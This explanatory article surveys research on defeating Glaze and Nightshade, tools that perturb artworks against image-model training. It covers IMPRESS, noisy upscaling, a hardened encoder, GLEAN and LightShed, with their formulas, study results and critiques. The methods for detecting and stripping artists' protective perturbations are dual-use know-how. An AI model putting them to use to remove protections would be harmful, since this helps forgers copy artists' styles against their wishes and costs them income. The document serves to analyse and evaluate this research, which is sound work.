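# Attacks on Glaze and Nightshade: From Early Purification Methods to LightShed

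## How Glaze and Nightshade work, and what it means to defeat them

Glaze and Nightshade are free programs that alter digital artworks before an artist posts them online. The altered picture looks almost the same as the original to a person, but an image-generating AI model that trains on it learns the wrong style (Glaze) or the wrong object (Nightshade). Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng's computer science group at the University of Chicago makes both tools. Since 2023, other researchers have published several methods for detecting the alterations, removing them, or training models that ignore them.

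The project began in September 2022, when professional artists approached the Chicago group about style mimicry, the use of a model to make new images in a particular artist's style. In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) describe an early case in which a Reddit user trained a model on the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and then gave the model away. Over 95 percent of the artists they surveyed posted work online, and 53 percent of those had already cut back or taken work down, or expected to. Artists who find customers through online portfolios could lose business this way, and Glaze was an attempt to let them keep posting.

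### How an image generator learns a style

Most of the models at issue are diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise step by step. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the common type as having two parts. One is an autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses an image into a short numerical description and whose decoder rebuilds an image from it. The other is a denoiser. During training, the software adds random noise to the numerical descriptions of captioned images, and the denoiser learns to predict that noise using the images' captions. To make a new image, the model starts from noise, removes it in stages guided by a text prompt, and passes the result to the decoder.

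Training such a model from scratch is expensive; Shan and colleagues put the cost at around $600,000 for Stable Diffusion, the leading open model of the time. Copying one artist is much cheaper because a forger can fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further on a small set of that artist's images. As few as 20 images are enough, and fine-tuning took Shan and colleagues an average of 18.3 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Afterwards, the model associates the artist's name with the features the images share.

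The denoiser works on the encoder's descriptions of pictures, never on their pixels. Glaze and Nightshade both exploit the fact that two pictures can look alike to a person but have quite different descriptions.

### Glaze: moving a picture towards another style

Glaze adds a perturbation, a small, computed change to the pixels. Earlier tools made similar changes to photographs of faces, but they aimed to make a model's whole description of an image less accurate. When the Chicago group tried those tools on art, the tools failed even with highly visible changes. An image generator's description covers far more than a face recognizer's, including objects, positions, colours and style, and most of the permitted change went into features unrelated to style.

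The remedy was to give the program an example of the same picture in a different style. It works in three steps.

1. Glaze picks a target style. It measures how far the artist's work lies from a large set of candidate styles, 1,119 of them in the original experiments, and chooses at random among those between the 50th and 75th percentile of distance. A target too close to the artist's own style would protect little, and one too far away would need a more visible perturbation.
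2. A style-transfer model repaints the artwork in the target style. Subject and composition stay roughly as they were, so the main difference between the two versions is style.
3. Glaze searches for a small change to the original artwork that brings its description close to the description of the repainted version. The artist posts this third image. The repainted version serves only as a guide.

Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, their reply to an early removal method, write the search in the third step as follows:

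$$\min_{\delta_x} \; \lVert \mathcal{E}(x+\delta_x) - \mathcal{E}(\Omega(x,T)) \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{LPIPS}(x+\delta_x,\, x) < p_G$$

Here *x* is the original artwork and δ*ₓ* is the perturbation, so *x* + δ*ₓ* is the picture the artist posts. *T* is the target style, Ω is the style-transfer model, and Ω(*x*, *T*) is the repainted version. ℰ is the encoder, which turns a picture into its description. The double bars with the small 2 give the straight-line distance between two descriptions, and "min" means the program looks for the perturbation that makes this distance smallest. LPIPS is a standard measure of how different two pictures look to people, and *p_G* is the limit on that difference. Without the limit, the program could replace the artwork with the repainted version.

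Glaze minimizes the distance between the two versions, though Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) mistakenly write in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* that Glaze maximizes it. Maximizing the distance would move the description in no particular direction, which is close to what the older face tools did.

A forger who fine-tunes on Glazed pictures therefore teaches the model to connect the artist's name with a style close to the target style. The Glaze Project gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that, once Glazed, the model represents much like a modern abstract painting in the style of Jackson Pollock. Even a partial shift is enough, because a blend of two styles, such as a realist portrait with Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes, is no use to someone who wants to pass off a copy.

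A higher limit on visible change lets the perturbation alter the look of the artist's work more. In the group's survey, more than 92 percent of artists were willing to post pictures with the perturbation at the strength used in the main experiments, and almost a third accepted four times that strength, which anyone can see. The marks show most in areas of flat, similar colour, where *GLEAN* (2024) describes them as looking like ripples. Perturbations are therefore harder to hide in cartoons and anime than in heavily textured paintings.

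### Nightshade: breaking the link between a word and a thing

Nightshade uses many of the same techniques as Glaze, but to poison training data. The artist places altered images where a company is likely to collect them, so that the company's model misbehaves after training. VentureBeat's *Nightshade, the free tool that poisons AI models, is now available* reports that the team describes Glaze as a defensive tool and Nightshade as an "offensive" one. Glaze protects an individual artist from a forger who fine-tunes a model on that artist's work, while Nightshade targets developers of general models who scrape images from the web, and the damage affects everyone who uses the model.

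Nightshade takes a picture of one thing, such as a cow, and generates a picture of something unrelated, such as a handbag. It then alters the cow picture until its description is close to the handbag picture's, again within a limit on visible change. People still see a cow, and the caption still contains the word "cow". A model trained on enough of these pairs starts to draw handbags when users ask for cows.

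A few poisoned pictures can affect a model trained on billions because only a small part of the training set bears on any one concept. Ordinary pictures of cows also differ so much in angle, setting and caption that their effects on the model partly cancel out, whereas Nightshade's pictures all shift the model in the same direction. In the team's 2023 experiments, on models of that year, the attack succeeded roughly 70 to 80 percent of the time with 50 poisoned samples and more than 84 percent of the time with 200. The damage also spread to related concepts. Martin and colleagues recount that poisoning "dog" degraded "wolf" and "puppy" too.

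### What the 2023 tests of Glaze found

Style has no agreed measure, so the Glaze experiments relied on artists' judgement. Participants looked at four original works and four attempted copies and rated how well Glaze had protected the artist. Without Glaze, under 5 percent rated the protection "successful" or "very successful" against Stable Diffusion's copies. With Glaze, the share was 94.3 percent for work by four working artists and 93.3 percent for work by historical artists. It was still 87.2 percent when only a quarter of an artist's pictures had been glazed.

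Shan and colleagues then tested ways a forger might try to defeat Glaze. When they added random noise to the Glazed pictures or compressed them heavily before fine-tuning, the score stayed above 87.4 percent. When they then used denoising and upscaling software to repair the damage, it stayed above 85.3 percent. They also retrained the model's encoder on Glazed examples to make it less sensitive to the perturbation, an approach known as robust training. The copies moved away from the false target style, but their quality fell sharply, and the score remained above 88.7 percent.

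Two details of these tests matter for later work. The artists counted an ugly copy as a success for Glaze, so a high score could mean that the perturbation had survived or only that the forger's processing had ruined the picture. Also, the repair software processed the finished copies rather than the training pictures. Thoroughly cleaning the training pictures before the model learns from them is a different attack, and one that a patient forger would be more likely to try.

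The paper also reports a small test of whether an outlier detector, given 20 genuine works by an artist, could pick out Glazed pictures among new ones. The detector found fewer than 53 percent of the Glazed pictures, and fewer than 65 percent of the pictures it flagged were Glazed.

### Three ways to defeat a protected image

When someone announces that a method "breaks" Glaze or Nightshade, the announcement may rest on any of three claims:

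- software can tell that an image carries a perturbation (detection);
- software can weaken or remove the perturbation (purification);
- a model that trains on the processed image learns what it would have learned from the original.

Martin and colleagues treat detection and purification as separate problems, since a detector only has to give a yes-or-no answer, while a purifier has to recover something close to the original picture. Popular accounts tend to combine them. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) reports its best-known figure, 99.98 percent of Nightshade images correctly flagged, for detection alone, while the University of Cambridge's announcement of the work describes a single process that ends with the image in its "original, unprotected form".

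Suppose an illustrator has 20 drawings online, all of them Glazed, and a forger's detector correctly flags every one. The forger can discard the drawings and have nothing to fine-tune on, or keep them and train a model that learns the blended style. Even perfect detection therefore doesn't let the forger copy the illustrator's style.

Nightshade is more vulnerable to the same detector, because a company with billions of pictures can easily do without the 20 that are poisoned. If the company discards them, the poison has no effect and the model will still draw cows. The illustrator's drawings do stay out of the training set, which was the goal for some artists.

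Purification can also fall short of the third claim. If a filter removes brushwork along with the perturbation, the cleaned picture no longer shows the forger the artist's true style. The third claim is the one that matters for mimicry, and Hönig and colleagues set a strict test for it. They call a method robust if it reproduces the artist's style even when every available picture by that artist is protected, and they compare its output with that of a model trained on the unprotected originals.

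The third claim can nearly hold even when the second does not. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) changes the encoder rather than the poisoned pictures, so that small changes in pixels no longer cause large changes in the encoder's description of the picture. In fine-tuning runs on 10,000 images, Nightshade's success rate stayed low as the share of poisoned pictures rose and as the perturbations grew stronger.

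### The artist moves first

An artist perturbs a picture once and publishes it. Anyone can keep a copy, and later versions of Glaze can't protect that copy. The forger then chooses a method, perhaps years later, with full knowledge of the protection.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) made this argument before Glaze existed, in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. They studied Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that perturb photographs of faces. Because users alter their photographs "once and for all", the alterations have to fool every future model. Someone building a face recognizer can develop an adaptive attack (one designed with knowledge of the defence) or simply wait for better models. They conclude that there will be no arms race in the usual sense, because users cannot go back and revise their alterations.

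The Chicago group answered that protecting art differs from protecting faces. A face recognizer outputs a name, which is often still correct when the perturbation is weakened. An image generator's output varies continuously, so even a weakened perturbation makes the imitation slightly worse, and that may be enough protection. This is a fair point about how hard it is to copy a style, but attackers can still develop new methods after the protected art is published, and the group warned from the start that a future method might overcome Glaze.

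By the same reasoning, Hönig and colleagues argue that a protection against style mimicry has to withstand any fine-tuning method, including ones the forger picks because they defeat it. The Chicago group keeps Glaze's code closed to make such methods harder to find, but the program is free, and anyone can run it on their own pictures and compare the results with the originals. Although the forger moves second, someone still has to find a working attack, and the protection may hold until then.

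### Versions and attacks, 2023 to 2026

A result against one version need not carry over to the next. The main experiments of Hönig and colleagues, for example, used Glaze 1.1.1.

- March 2023: The Chicago group released Glaze to the public. Within three months other people had tried to bypass it, among other ways by repeatedly smoothing the pixels, which did not work in the group's own test.
- Later in 2023: Glaze 1.0 followed, and Tom's Hardware's *Glaze 1.0 Modifies Art to Block AI-Generated Imitations* covered it.
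- October 2023: Glaze 1.1.
- December 2023: IMPRESS, the first purification method designed against such tools, appeared at the NeurIPS conference, and the Glaze team replied.
- January 2024: Nightshade became available as a program. The University of Chicago's *AI poisoning tool Nightshade received 250,000 downloads in 5 days* (2024) dates from 30 January.
- February 2024: Glaze 1.1.1 fixed a bug that had made the perturbations more visible.
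- April 2024: Glaze 2.0. Softpedia's *Glaze Changelog* (2024) lists its improvements, among them stronger protection for smooth art such as anime, under the old number 1.1.1.
- June 2024: Hönig and colleagues published noisy upscaling, a purification method. The Glaze Project responded with Glaze 2.1.
- September 2024: *GLEAN* proposed another way to remove Glaze's perturbations.
- April 2025: The more robust encoder described above kept Nightshade's success rate low.
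- August 2025: LightShed, which detects and removes perturbations, appeared at the USENIX Security conference.
- February 2026: *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) turned general-purpose image-editing models against protective perturbations.
- May 2026: The Glaze Project's *Glaze and Nightshade* page still offered Glaze 2.1 for download.

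## Can a cleaned image be used to copy an artist's style?

LightShed learns to clean protected pictures by training on output from Glaze and Nightshade. Other methods work without such training, either by exploiting the way image generators process any picture or by using ordinary software for repairing damaged ones. Researchers who attack the protection tools and those who defend them agree that these methods can weaken a perturbation, but disagree about how well a model trained on the cleaned pictures can copy the artist's style.

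### IMPRESS: using the autoencoder as a test

*IMPRESS* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that a Glazed picture changes visibly when it passes through a diffusion model's autoencoder, while an ordinary picture comes out almost unchanged. This happens because Glaze has moved the encoder's description of the picture towards another style, and the decoder works only from that description. A protected Monet, for example, may come back looking more like Cubism.

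IMPRESS adjusts the protected picture until the autoencoder changes it as little as possible. In the notation used earlier for Glaze, it looks for a second perturbation, δ*ₚ*, to add to the Glazed picture *x_g*:

$$\min_{\delta_p} \; \lVert (x_g+\delta_p) - \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x_g+\delta_p)) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{LPIPS}(x_g+\delta_p,\, x_g) < p_I$$

ℰ is the encoder and 𝒟 the decoder, so the first expression measures the gap between a picture and its rebuilt version. The limit *p_I* keeps the result looking like the Glazed picture. The forger doesn't have the original, but the Glazed picture looks almost the same, so a result close to it is also close to the original. The method relies on the assumption that closing the gap will also bring back the original's description. The formula doesn't guarantee this, since many pictures pass through an autoencoder unchanged.

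To test IMPRESS, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 24 works by each artist. They then used CLIP, a model that scores how well pictures match words, to sort the generated pictures into about 40 art genres. A copy counted as successful if the artist's genre was among the top three results. The success rate was 90.8 percent after training on clean art, 42.5 percent after training on protected art, and 87.0 percent after training on protected art cleaned with IMPRESS. Compressing or shrinking the protected art instead raised the rate to only about 65 percent. A second automatic classifier gave similar results, with rates of 95.4 percent for clean art and 82.3 percent after IMPRESS.

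The IMPRESS paper also tests a version of Glaze designed to resist purification. This version penalized perturbations that made a picture change when it passed through the autoencoder, but IMPRESS still restored the rate to 81.9 percent. The penalty conflicts with Glaze's purpose, because Glaze has to make the picture's encoding resemble a different style, and the autoencoder exposes that mismatch.

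All these figures come from tests on a reconstruction of Glaze, which Cao and colleagues built from the April 2023 version of the Glaze paper. They did not test the released program.

### The Chicago team's reply to IMPRESS

Shan and colleagues ran the IMPRESS code and got much worse copies. They objected mainly to the choice of artists. The original experiments used historical painters, and a model initially trained on hundreds of Monets can produce something like a Monet whatever happens during fine-tuning. Living artists have more to lose from mimicry, and their work is what the model has learned less well. When Shan and colleagues repeated the attack on art by Karla Ortiz and Kim van Deun, the copies contained many artifacts (stray marks and distortions).

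Imitations of historical artists who painted smoothly, such as Ivan Shishkin and Ivan Aivazovsky, also came out full of artifacts, probably because small errors show on an even surface. IMPRESS blurred even unprotected pictures and removed texture, so a forger who uses it loses some of the artist's brushwork whether or not Glaze was applied.

The reply shows all this through example pictures, without counts or raters. They show that IMPRESS can fail on living artists' work, but not how often it does.

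The team's criticism of the measure is stronger. CLIP genre accuracy measures only whether a picture looks like its genre, so a badly damaged Cubist painting can still score well even if nobody would mistake it for the artist's own work. The Chicago group used the measure in its own Glaze paper but dropped it with Glaze 1.1 in October 2023.

### Noisy upscaling

Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr set out to answer these objections in June 2024. They included living artists, relied on human judgement and applied their strict test, in which the forger has access only to protected pictures.

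They tested four ways of getting around the protection:

- adding random noise to the pictures before training;
- DiffPure, in which a diffusion model partly covers each picture in noise and then removes the noise;
- noisy upscaling, a new method;
- IMPRESS++, their extended version of IMPRESS, which also steers the finished model away from the false style and cleans up its output.

The first three methods change only the training images. A forger could therefore use these methods with a commercial fine-tuning service, without access to the model's inner workings.

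An upscaler enlarges a picture by predicting detail that the small version lacks. Used alone, it mostly preserves the perturbation as part of the picture. Adding random noise alone doesn't remove the perturbation either. Adding noise and then upscaling works far better because Hönig and colleagues chose an upscaler trained on pictures with added noise. It removes much of the perturbation along with the noise as it fills in plausible detail.

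The Glaze team had tried a similar method in 2023, using heavy compression instead of noise. The upscaler had not learned to remove compression marks, so it magnified them. The team reported that the method was ineffective, but replacing the compression with noise made it the strongest of the four.

### How the user study measured success

Besides Glaze 1.1.1, the study covered Mist, which also targets the encoder, and Anti-DreamBooth, which tries to increase the denoiser's errors. It used work by five contemporary artists from the portfolio site ArtStation and five historical artists, including Albrecht Dürer and Edvard Munch. For each artist, Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures and had it generate ten new images of subjects such as a shoe or an astronaut riding a horse.

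Raters then compared two images generated from the same prompt. One came from a model trained on protected art that had usually undergone one of the four treatments, and the other from a model trained on the artist's unprotected art. Five raters saw each pair beside genuine works by the artist and answered one question about quality and another about style.

Ten requests and five raters give 50 judgments per artist on each question. The success rate is the share that favours the copy made from protected art:

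$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{judgments favouring the copy from protected art}}{10 \times 5}$$

If 21 of the 50 judgments favour that copy, the rate is 42 percent. A rate of 50 percent means that raters can't distinguish the copy from one made from unprotected art. A rate near zero means that the protection nearly always makes the copy worse. The rate only compares the two copies, so 50 percent doesn't mean that either is good. In a separate check, raters called the copies from unprotected art at least somewhat successful in just over 70 percent of cases.

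### What the study found for Glaze

Without any attempt at circumvention, raters preferred the copy from Glazed art about 30 percent of the time. With noisy upscaling, the median across artists rose to about 40 percent. The averages for each treatment were:

| Treatment of the Glazed art | Quality | Style |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 30.8% |
| Random noise | 29.6% | 35.4% |
| DiffPure | 32.0% | 37.6% |
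| IMPRESS++ | 35.4% | 27.8% |
| Noisy upscaling | 39.4% | 41.6% |
| Best of the four for each image | 56.6% | 51.2% |

The 30 percent figure is as damaging to Glaze as the 40 percent one. Hönig and colleagues calculate that, based on the original Glaze study, copies from Glazed art should win at most 10 percent of comparisons. Such a copy should win only if it succeeded, which happened in about 6 percent of cases in that study, or if the copy from unprotected art failed, which happened in about 4 percent. The comparison between the two studies is rough because they asked different people different questions, but a threefold gap still needs an explanation.

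The fine-tuning software is the most likely reason Glaze did worse in Hönig and colleagues' tests than in its own team's. Hönig and colleagues used a popular public script that they had not designed to defeat Glaze. The script that the Glaze team sent them ran on Stable Diffusion 1.5, though the Glaze paper named version 2.1, and it made noticeably worse copies even of unprotected art. If so, Glaze's measured success in 2023 came partly from testing it against software that copied styles poorly.

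The paper concludes that its best methods produce copies "on average, indistinguishable" from copies of unprotected art. For Glaze, this conclusion depends on the last row of the table, where the forger tries all four methods and keeps the best result for each image. A real forger could do this, but the study chose the best result using the preferences of only five raters per pair, so that result will tend to look better than it really is. With noisy upscaling alone, raters still preferred the copy from unprotected art by roughly 60 to 40, so some protection survived, though perhaps too little to keep an artist from losing commissions.

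Noisy upscaling worked about equally well on historical and contemporary artists, scoring 42.2 percent and 43.5 percent respectively across all three tools. For Glaze alone, the scores were about 43 percent for historical artists and 38 percent for contemporary ones, a small gap given that each group had five artists. Noisy upscaling therefore did not share the weakness on contemporary artists that the Chicago team had found in IMPRESS.

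Differences between individual artists were much larger. Glaze did little to protect Alphonse Mucha's style even before any treatment. Raters judging style preferred the copy from Glazed art 48 percent of the time. For one contemporary artist the figure was 8 percent, and noisy upscaling raised it only to 30 percent, but the model also struggled to copy that artist from unprotected work. Glaze doesn't show users how well it protects their style, so an artist can't know which case applies.

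The raters were crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the Chicago team doubts that they can judge style well. Hönig and colleagues wanted to recruit artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to help show that the tools fail. A few agreed that the copies of their own styles were successful. The researchers also argue that ordinary people buy art, so their judgement affects artists' income. That is reasonable for commercial illustration, but less so where the buyers are art directors who know the artist's work well. In the first trial of the survey, answers were barely better than guessing. The researchers then added training and excluded anyone who failed more than a fifth of the control questions.

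Glaze 2.0 came out after the study had ended. Hönig and colleagues tested it on one artist, Stas Voloshin, who draws in a cartoon style, and judged the results by eye. The new version left more visible marks on the pictures, but noisy upscaling still produced what they considered almost perfect mimicry.

### The Glaze team's technical reply, and version 2.1

The Glaze team reproduced the attack and confirmed that it significantly damaged version 1's protection and did some damage to version 2.0's, but objected that noisy upscaling also destroys the art. The team compares the added noise to a shotgun blast that leaves many small holes, which the upscaler fills with guesses. Removing more of the perturbation also removes more of the artist's detail. The team says faces and textured or high-contrast work suffer most, while flat, smooth styles such as anime are easier to clean, partly because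 the model has already learned them well.

IMPRESS had difficulty with smooth art, but noisy upscaling handles it easily. One method may therefore fail on an artist's style where the other succeeds, and a forger can choose between them. Voloshin's cartoons are smooth, so they were a favourable test for the attack on Glaze 2.0.

Hönig and colleagues had looked for this kind of damage. They ran noisy upscaling on unprotected originals, two works by each of six artists, and asked raters to compare the results with the originals. Raters preferred the processed picture 50 percent of the time on quality and 48.3 percent on style. This is evidence against obvious damage, but the test covered only 12 works, and crowd workers may not notice lost brushwork that a painter would see at once. The Glaze team first tested the attack with its own version of the upscaler. After receiving the researchers'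 code, it acknowledged that the researchers' version produced better pictures.

The Glaze team responded by releasing Glaze 2.1, with what it called "short term tweaks" to make version 2.0 more resistant to noisy upscaling. It has not explained what the tweaks are. Its evidence is a set of sample results on detailed photographs, heavily textured art and art with smooth colours. The team made and chose the samples itself, gave no success rates and used no raters. Hönig and colleagues accept that 2.1 protects against the specific attacks in their paper, but they report no test of it.

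### Changing the model instead of the picture

All the methods so far clean pictures one at a time, which takes a lot of computation for a company with billions of them. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (April 2025) reduces this work with SRL-VAE, a method that retrains the encoder once so that protected pictures no longer need cleaning.

Training alternates between finding the small change to a picture that most disrupts the autoencoder's output and adjusting the encoder so that the autoencoder rebuilds the original picture despite that change. A further term in the training objective keeps the encoder's descriptions of clean pictures close to what they were before training, so that the rest of the image generator can still use them. The training used 100,000 ordinary images from the web.

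Shan and colleagues tried to harden an encoder in 2023 and found that the copies lost quality. SRL-VAE largely avoids this loss. On a standard set of photographs, it rebuilt clean pictures slightly better than the old autoencoder on most measures.

The researchers tested both Glaze and Nightshade, but in different ways, and the main text gives no version number for either. For Nightshade, they ran the actual attack by fine-tuning a model on poisoned pictures. They counted the poison as successful when the generated image matched the prompt poorly according to CLIP. After training on poisoned pictures of cakes, the ordinary model drew cars when asked for cakes, while the model with the new encoder still drew cakes. The low success rates described earlier held even for visible perturbations almost twice as strong as those used to train the encoder. This is direct evidence that a developer can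 weaken Nightshade without finding any poisoned pictures, at least during fine-tuning.

The Glaze experiment tested image editing. A model altered 100 protected photographs, and the results were compared with edits of the unprotected versions. The new encoder reduced the FID, a measure of the distance between the two sets of images, from 86.4 to 57.3. No model was trained on an artist's work, so the experiment doesn't show whether the encoder would help a forger copy a style.

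### General-purpose image editors in 2026

By 2026 a forger no longer needed a specialized method to attack many protection tools. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (February 2026), researchers gave protected pictures to ordinary editing models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a short instruction to remove noise. Newer and larger models generally did better. The eight case studies covered watermarks, protections for faces and one tool against style mimicry, Mist, but not Glaze or Nightshade.

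After the open model FLUX cleaned 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist, CLIP's top three guesses included the right style for 74.6 percent of copies, up from 1.3 percent. However, the Chicago team had rejected this kind of automatic measure, and Van Gogh is one of the most familiar painters in any training set. The researchers also ran a small study with human raters, but it used pictures of cats and didn't test whether an artist's style could be copied. Raters preferred images based on GPT-4o's cleaning to images based on noisy upscaling. They often preferred the GPT-4o images even to those based on unprotected pictures, which suggests that the model had improved the pictures as well as cleaning them. That could be a drawback for a forger, since an improved picture may keep less of the artist's style.

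*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, March 2026) offers a reason why general editors do so well. A protection tool computes its perturbation against one model, and the perturbation often has much less effect on a model with a different design. A forger can therefore clean a picture with one model and use the result in another. The paper's cleaner, EditorClean, is a version of FLUX trained on about 2,000 public images with random noise added, none of which were protected pictures.

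Zhao and colleagues tested six tools, including Mist but not Glaze or Nightshade, and used only automatic measures. Most of the experiments concerned editing, where cleaning brought the results close to edits of unprotected pictures. A smaller experiment on three artists was closer to style mimicry. Copies from Mist-protected art matched the right genre 0.7 percent of the time before cleaning and 99.3 percent after it, but plain JPEG compression also raised the rate to 90.3 percent. By contrast, when the Chicago team compressed Glazed pictures in 2023, artists still judged the protection successful in most cases. Glaze also depends on a particular model's encoder, so a change of model might weaken it too, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

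## LightShed: learning to recognize and subtract the perturbation

Anyone can download Glaze and Nightshade and run them on any picture. An attacker who does this with ten thousand pictures gets ten thousand before-and-after pairs, and subtracting the original from the protected version in each pair gives the perturbation the tool added. With enough pairs, the attacker can train a network to predict the perturbation from a protected picture alone. The Chicago group keeps Glaze's code closed, but this doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker needs only the program's output. By mid-2025, according to the LightShed project's website, people had downloaded the two tools 8.8 million times.

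### GLEAN, a forerunner

Justin Lyu Kim and Kyoungwan Woo tried this approach in *GLEAN* in September 2024. They Glazed 120,000 artworks generated with Stable Diffusion, using varying strengths and several versions of the program, including 2.1, which was released in response to noisy upscaling. They would have preferred paintings by people, but Glaze ran only as a desktop program for Windows and macOS, and they estimated that processing a large collection of real paintings would take four to seven months on one graphics card. The way the Chicago group distributes Glaze therefore slowed preparation for the attack but did not prevent it.

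GLEAN's network predicts the residual, the difference between a Glazed picture and the original, and the software subtracts that prediction from the Glazed picture. During training, a second network learns to distinguish predicted residuals from real ones, which helps the first improve its predictions. Because Glaze's ripples are fairly regular, part of the network works on the picture's Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of repeating waves. Kim and Woo based the design on an upscaler with only 37,000 parameters, tiny by current standards, and expected a larger network to do better.

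To test the result, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on original, Glazed and cleaned works by Gustave Doré, Rembrandt and Van Gogh, and asked 20 volunteers which copies they preferred. Averaged over the three artists, the volunteers chose copies based on the originals 45 percent of the time, those based on cleaned art 40 percent and those based on Glazed art 15 percent. For Rembrandt, they chose copies based on cleaned art slightly more often than those based on the originals.

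The test has the same weakness as the IMPRESS experiments, since all three artists are famous. GLEAN also sometimes removed wrinkles or patterns in the paint as if they were part of the perturbation, although Kim and Woo judged that the mimicry still worked in those cases. They had no way to tell which pictures on the web were Glazed, but suggested that a forger could try both the cleaned and uncleaned versions of each picture, or build a detector.

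### How LightShed works

LightShed combines a detector with a method for removing the perturbation. Hanna Foerster of the University of Cambridge did the work during an internship at the Technical University of Darmstadt, with colleagues there and at the University of Texas at San Antonio. Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?* (2025) reports that they trained LightShed's network on clean and protected versions of the same images. Foerster told the magazine that the perturbation differs from picture to picture, but "it's still the same process that is applied".

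In practice, LightShed has to learn what the perturbations look like before it can detect them, although the project's website lists detection first and learning second. Martin and colleagues obtained and studied the trained model, and they describe how it processes a new picture.

LightShed's autoencoder rebuilds only the perturbation, whereas an ordinary autoencoder tries to rebuild the whole picture. Its encoder suppresses the subject of the picture, and its decoder produces a map of what a protection tool seems to have added. A clean picture should give an almost blank map, since it has no perturbation to rebuild.

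LightShed then measures how much information the map contains. If *y* is the incoming picture, *f* the autoencoder and δ̂ the map, the procedure is:

$$\hat{\delta} = f(y), \qquad H(\hat{\delta}) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad y_{\text{clean}} = y - \hat{\delta} \;\; \text{if } H(\hat{\delta}) > \tau$$

*H* is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of information, and *pᵢ* is the share of the map's pixels that have the value *i*. The entropy is zero if every pixel has the same value, and 1 if half the pixels have one value and half another. LightShed flags the picture when the entropy exceeds a threshold *τ*, which Martin and colleagues put at about 0.07. A map would be at about that threshold if one in every 120 pixels had the same non-blank value and the rest were blank.

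Descriptions of LightShed often call the perturbations "low-entropy" because they are simpler and more regular than the artwork they sit in, so a network can learn to isolate them. They still contain far more information than a blank map, so a rule that flags high entropy can detect them.

The final step subtracts the map of the estimated perturbation, δ̂, from the protected picture, *x* + δ, where *x* is the original and δ is the actual perturbation. This leaves *x* + (δ − δ̂), so every error in the map remains in the cleaned picture. If the map misses part of the perturbation, that part stays, and if it includes some of the artist's brushwork, that brushwork is removed, as happened with GLEAN. Noisy upscaling redraws the whole picture, but subtraction doesn't change areas where the map is blank, so in principle it could keep more of the artist's detail.

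### What 99.98 percent means

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98 percent of images protected with Nightshade and flagged none of the clean ones.

The University of Cambridge and the project's website call the 99.98 percent figure "accuracy". Accuracy normally means the share of all pictures, protected and clean, that a detector classifies correctly, and it can be misleading when protected pictures are rare. For example, if one picture in a hundred is protected, a program that never flags anything is 99 percent accurate.

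The true negative rate matters a lot to a company that collects pictures from the web, because nearly all of those pictures are clean. Suppose the company has a million pictures and 1 percent of them carry a Nightshade perturbation. The table compares the reported result with that of a hypothetical detector that is slightly worse on clean pictures.

| | Reported: true negative rate 100% | Hypothetical: true negative rate 99.9% |
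|---|---|---|
| Protected pictures flagged | 9,998 | 9,998 |
| Protected pictures missed | 2 | 2 |
| Clean pictures flagged | 0 | 990 |
| Share of flagged pictures that are clean | 0% | 9% |

If only one picture in a thousand were protected, the hypothetical detector would be wrong about half the time when it flagged something.

By a common statistical rule of thumb, a detector that makes no mistakes on *n* clean test pictures could still have a true error rate as high as 3/*n*. For a test with 3,000 clean pictures, that limit would be 0.1 percent, the same as in the hypothetical case above.

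The abstract of the LightShed paper lists Glaze among the tools the method defeats, but gives numbers only for Nightshade. It describes removal as "effectively depoisoning" the pictures and gives no figure for it. This could mean that the cleaned pictures closely resemble the originals, or that a model trained on them learns normally. The second claim is much stronger, because a small leftover perturbation may be invisible and still affect training.

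### Was Nightshade supposed to be hard to detect?

Keegan interviewed Shawn Shan, the lead student author of the Nightshade paper, for the news site The Markup in November 2023 (*Meet Nightshade*). Shan said the team had designed the tool to make poisoned pictures "very hard to separate" from good ones. Foerster and colleagues showed that this is no longer true of the version of Nightshade they tested.

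Shan was contrasting Nightshade with a cruder kind of poisoning, in which someone posts a picture of a cat and labels it a dog. Software can catch that easily by comparing the picture with its caption. A Nightshade picture passes such a check more easily, since it looks like a cat and its caption describes a cat. LightShed looks for traces of the tool in the pixels and doesn't need the caption, so a matching caption offers no protection against it.

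When asked about countermeasures, Shan told Keegan that "there perhaps are ways to tell the difference" and that AI companies had plenty of people to look for them. A small academic group developed LightShed without needing a company's resources.

### Why the perturbations are recognizable

Although Glaze and Nightshade compute a separate perturbation for every picture, Martin and colleagues looked for a common pattern in two ways. They ran LightShed, without retraining it, on nine artworks in four versions each (clean, Glaze only, Nightshade only, and Nightshade followed by Glaze), for a total of 36 pictures. They also analysed the perturbations directly on another 42 images, half of them digital illustrations and half stylized 3D renderings. These samples are small, so they are better suited to showing how detection can work than to measuring how often it does.

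LightShed's internal representations of the four versions of an artwork (clean, Glazed, Nightshade, and protected by both) stayed close together, so they still depended mostly on the picture's content. Within each group, the clean and Nightshade versions were distinguishable, while the Glazed and doubly protected versions overlapped. The encoder's middle layers responded most strongly to protection, with a few channels accounting for much of the response, and the deepest layers responded much less. This suggests that LightShed relies more on texture-like patterns than on the picture's meaning.

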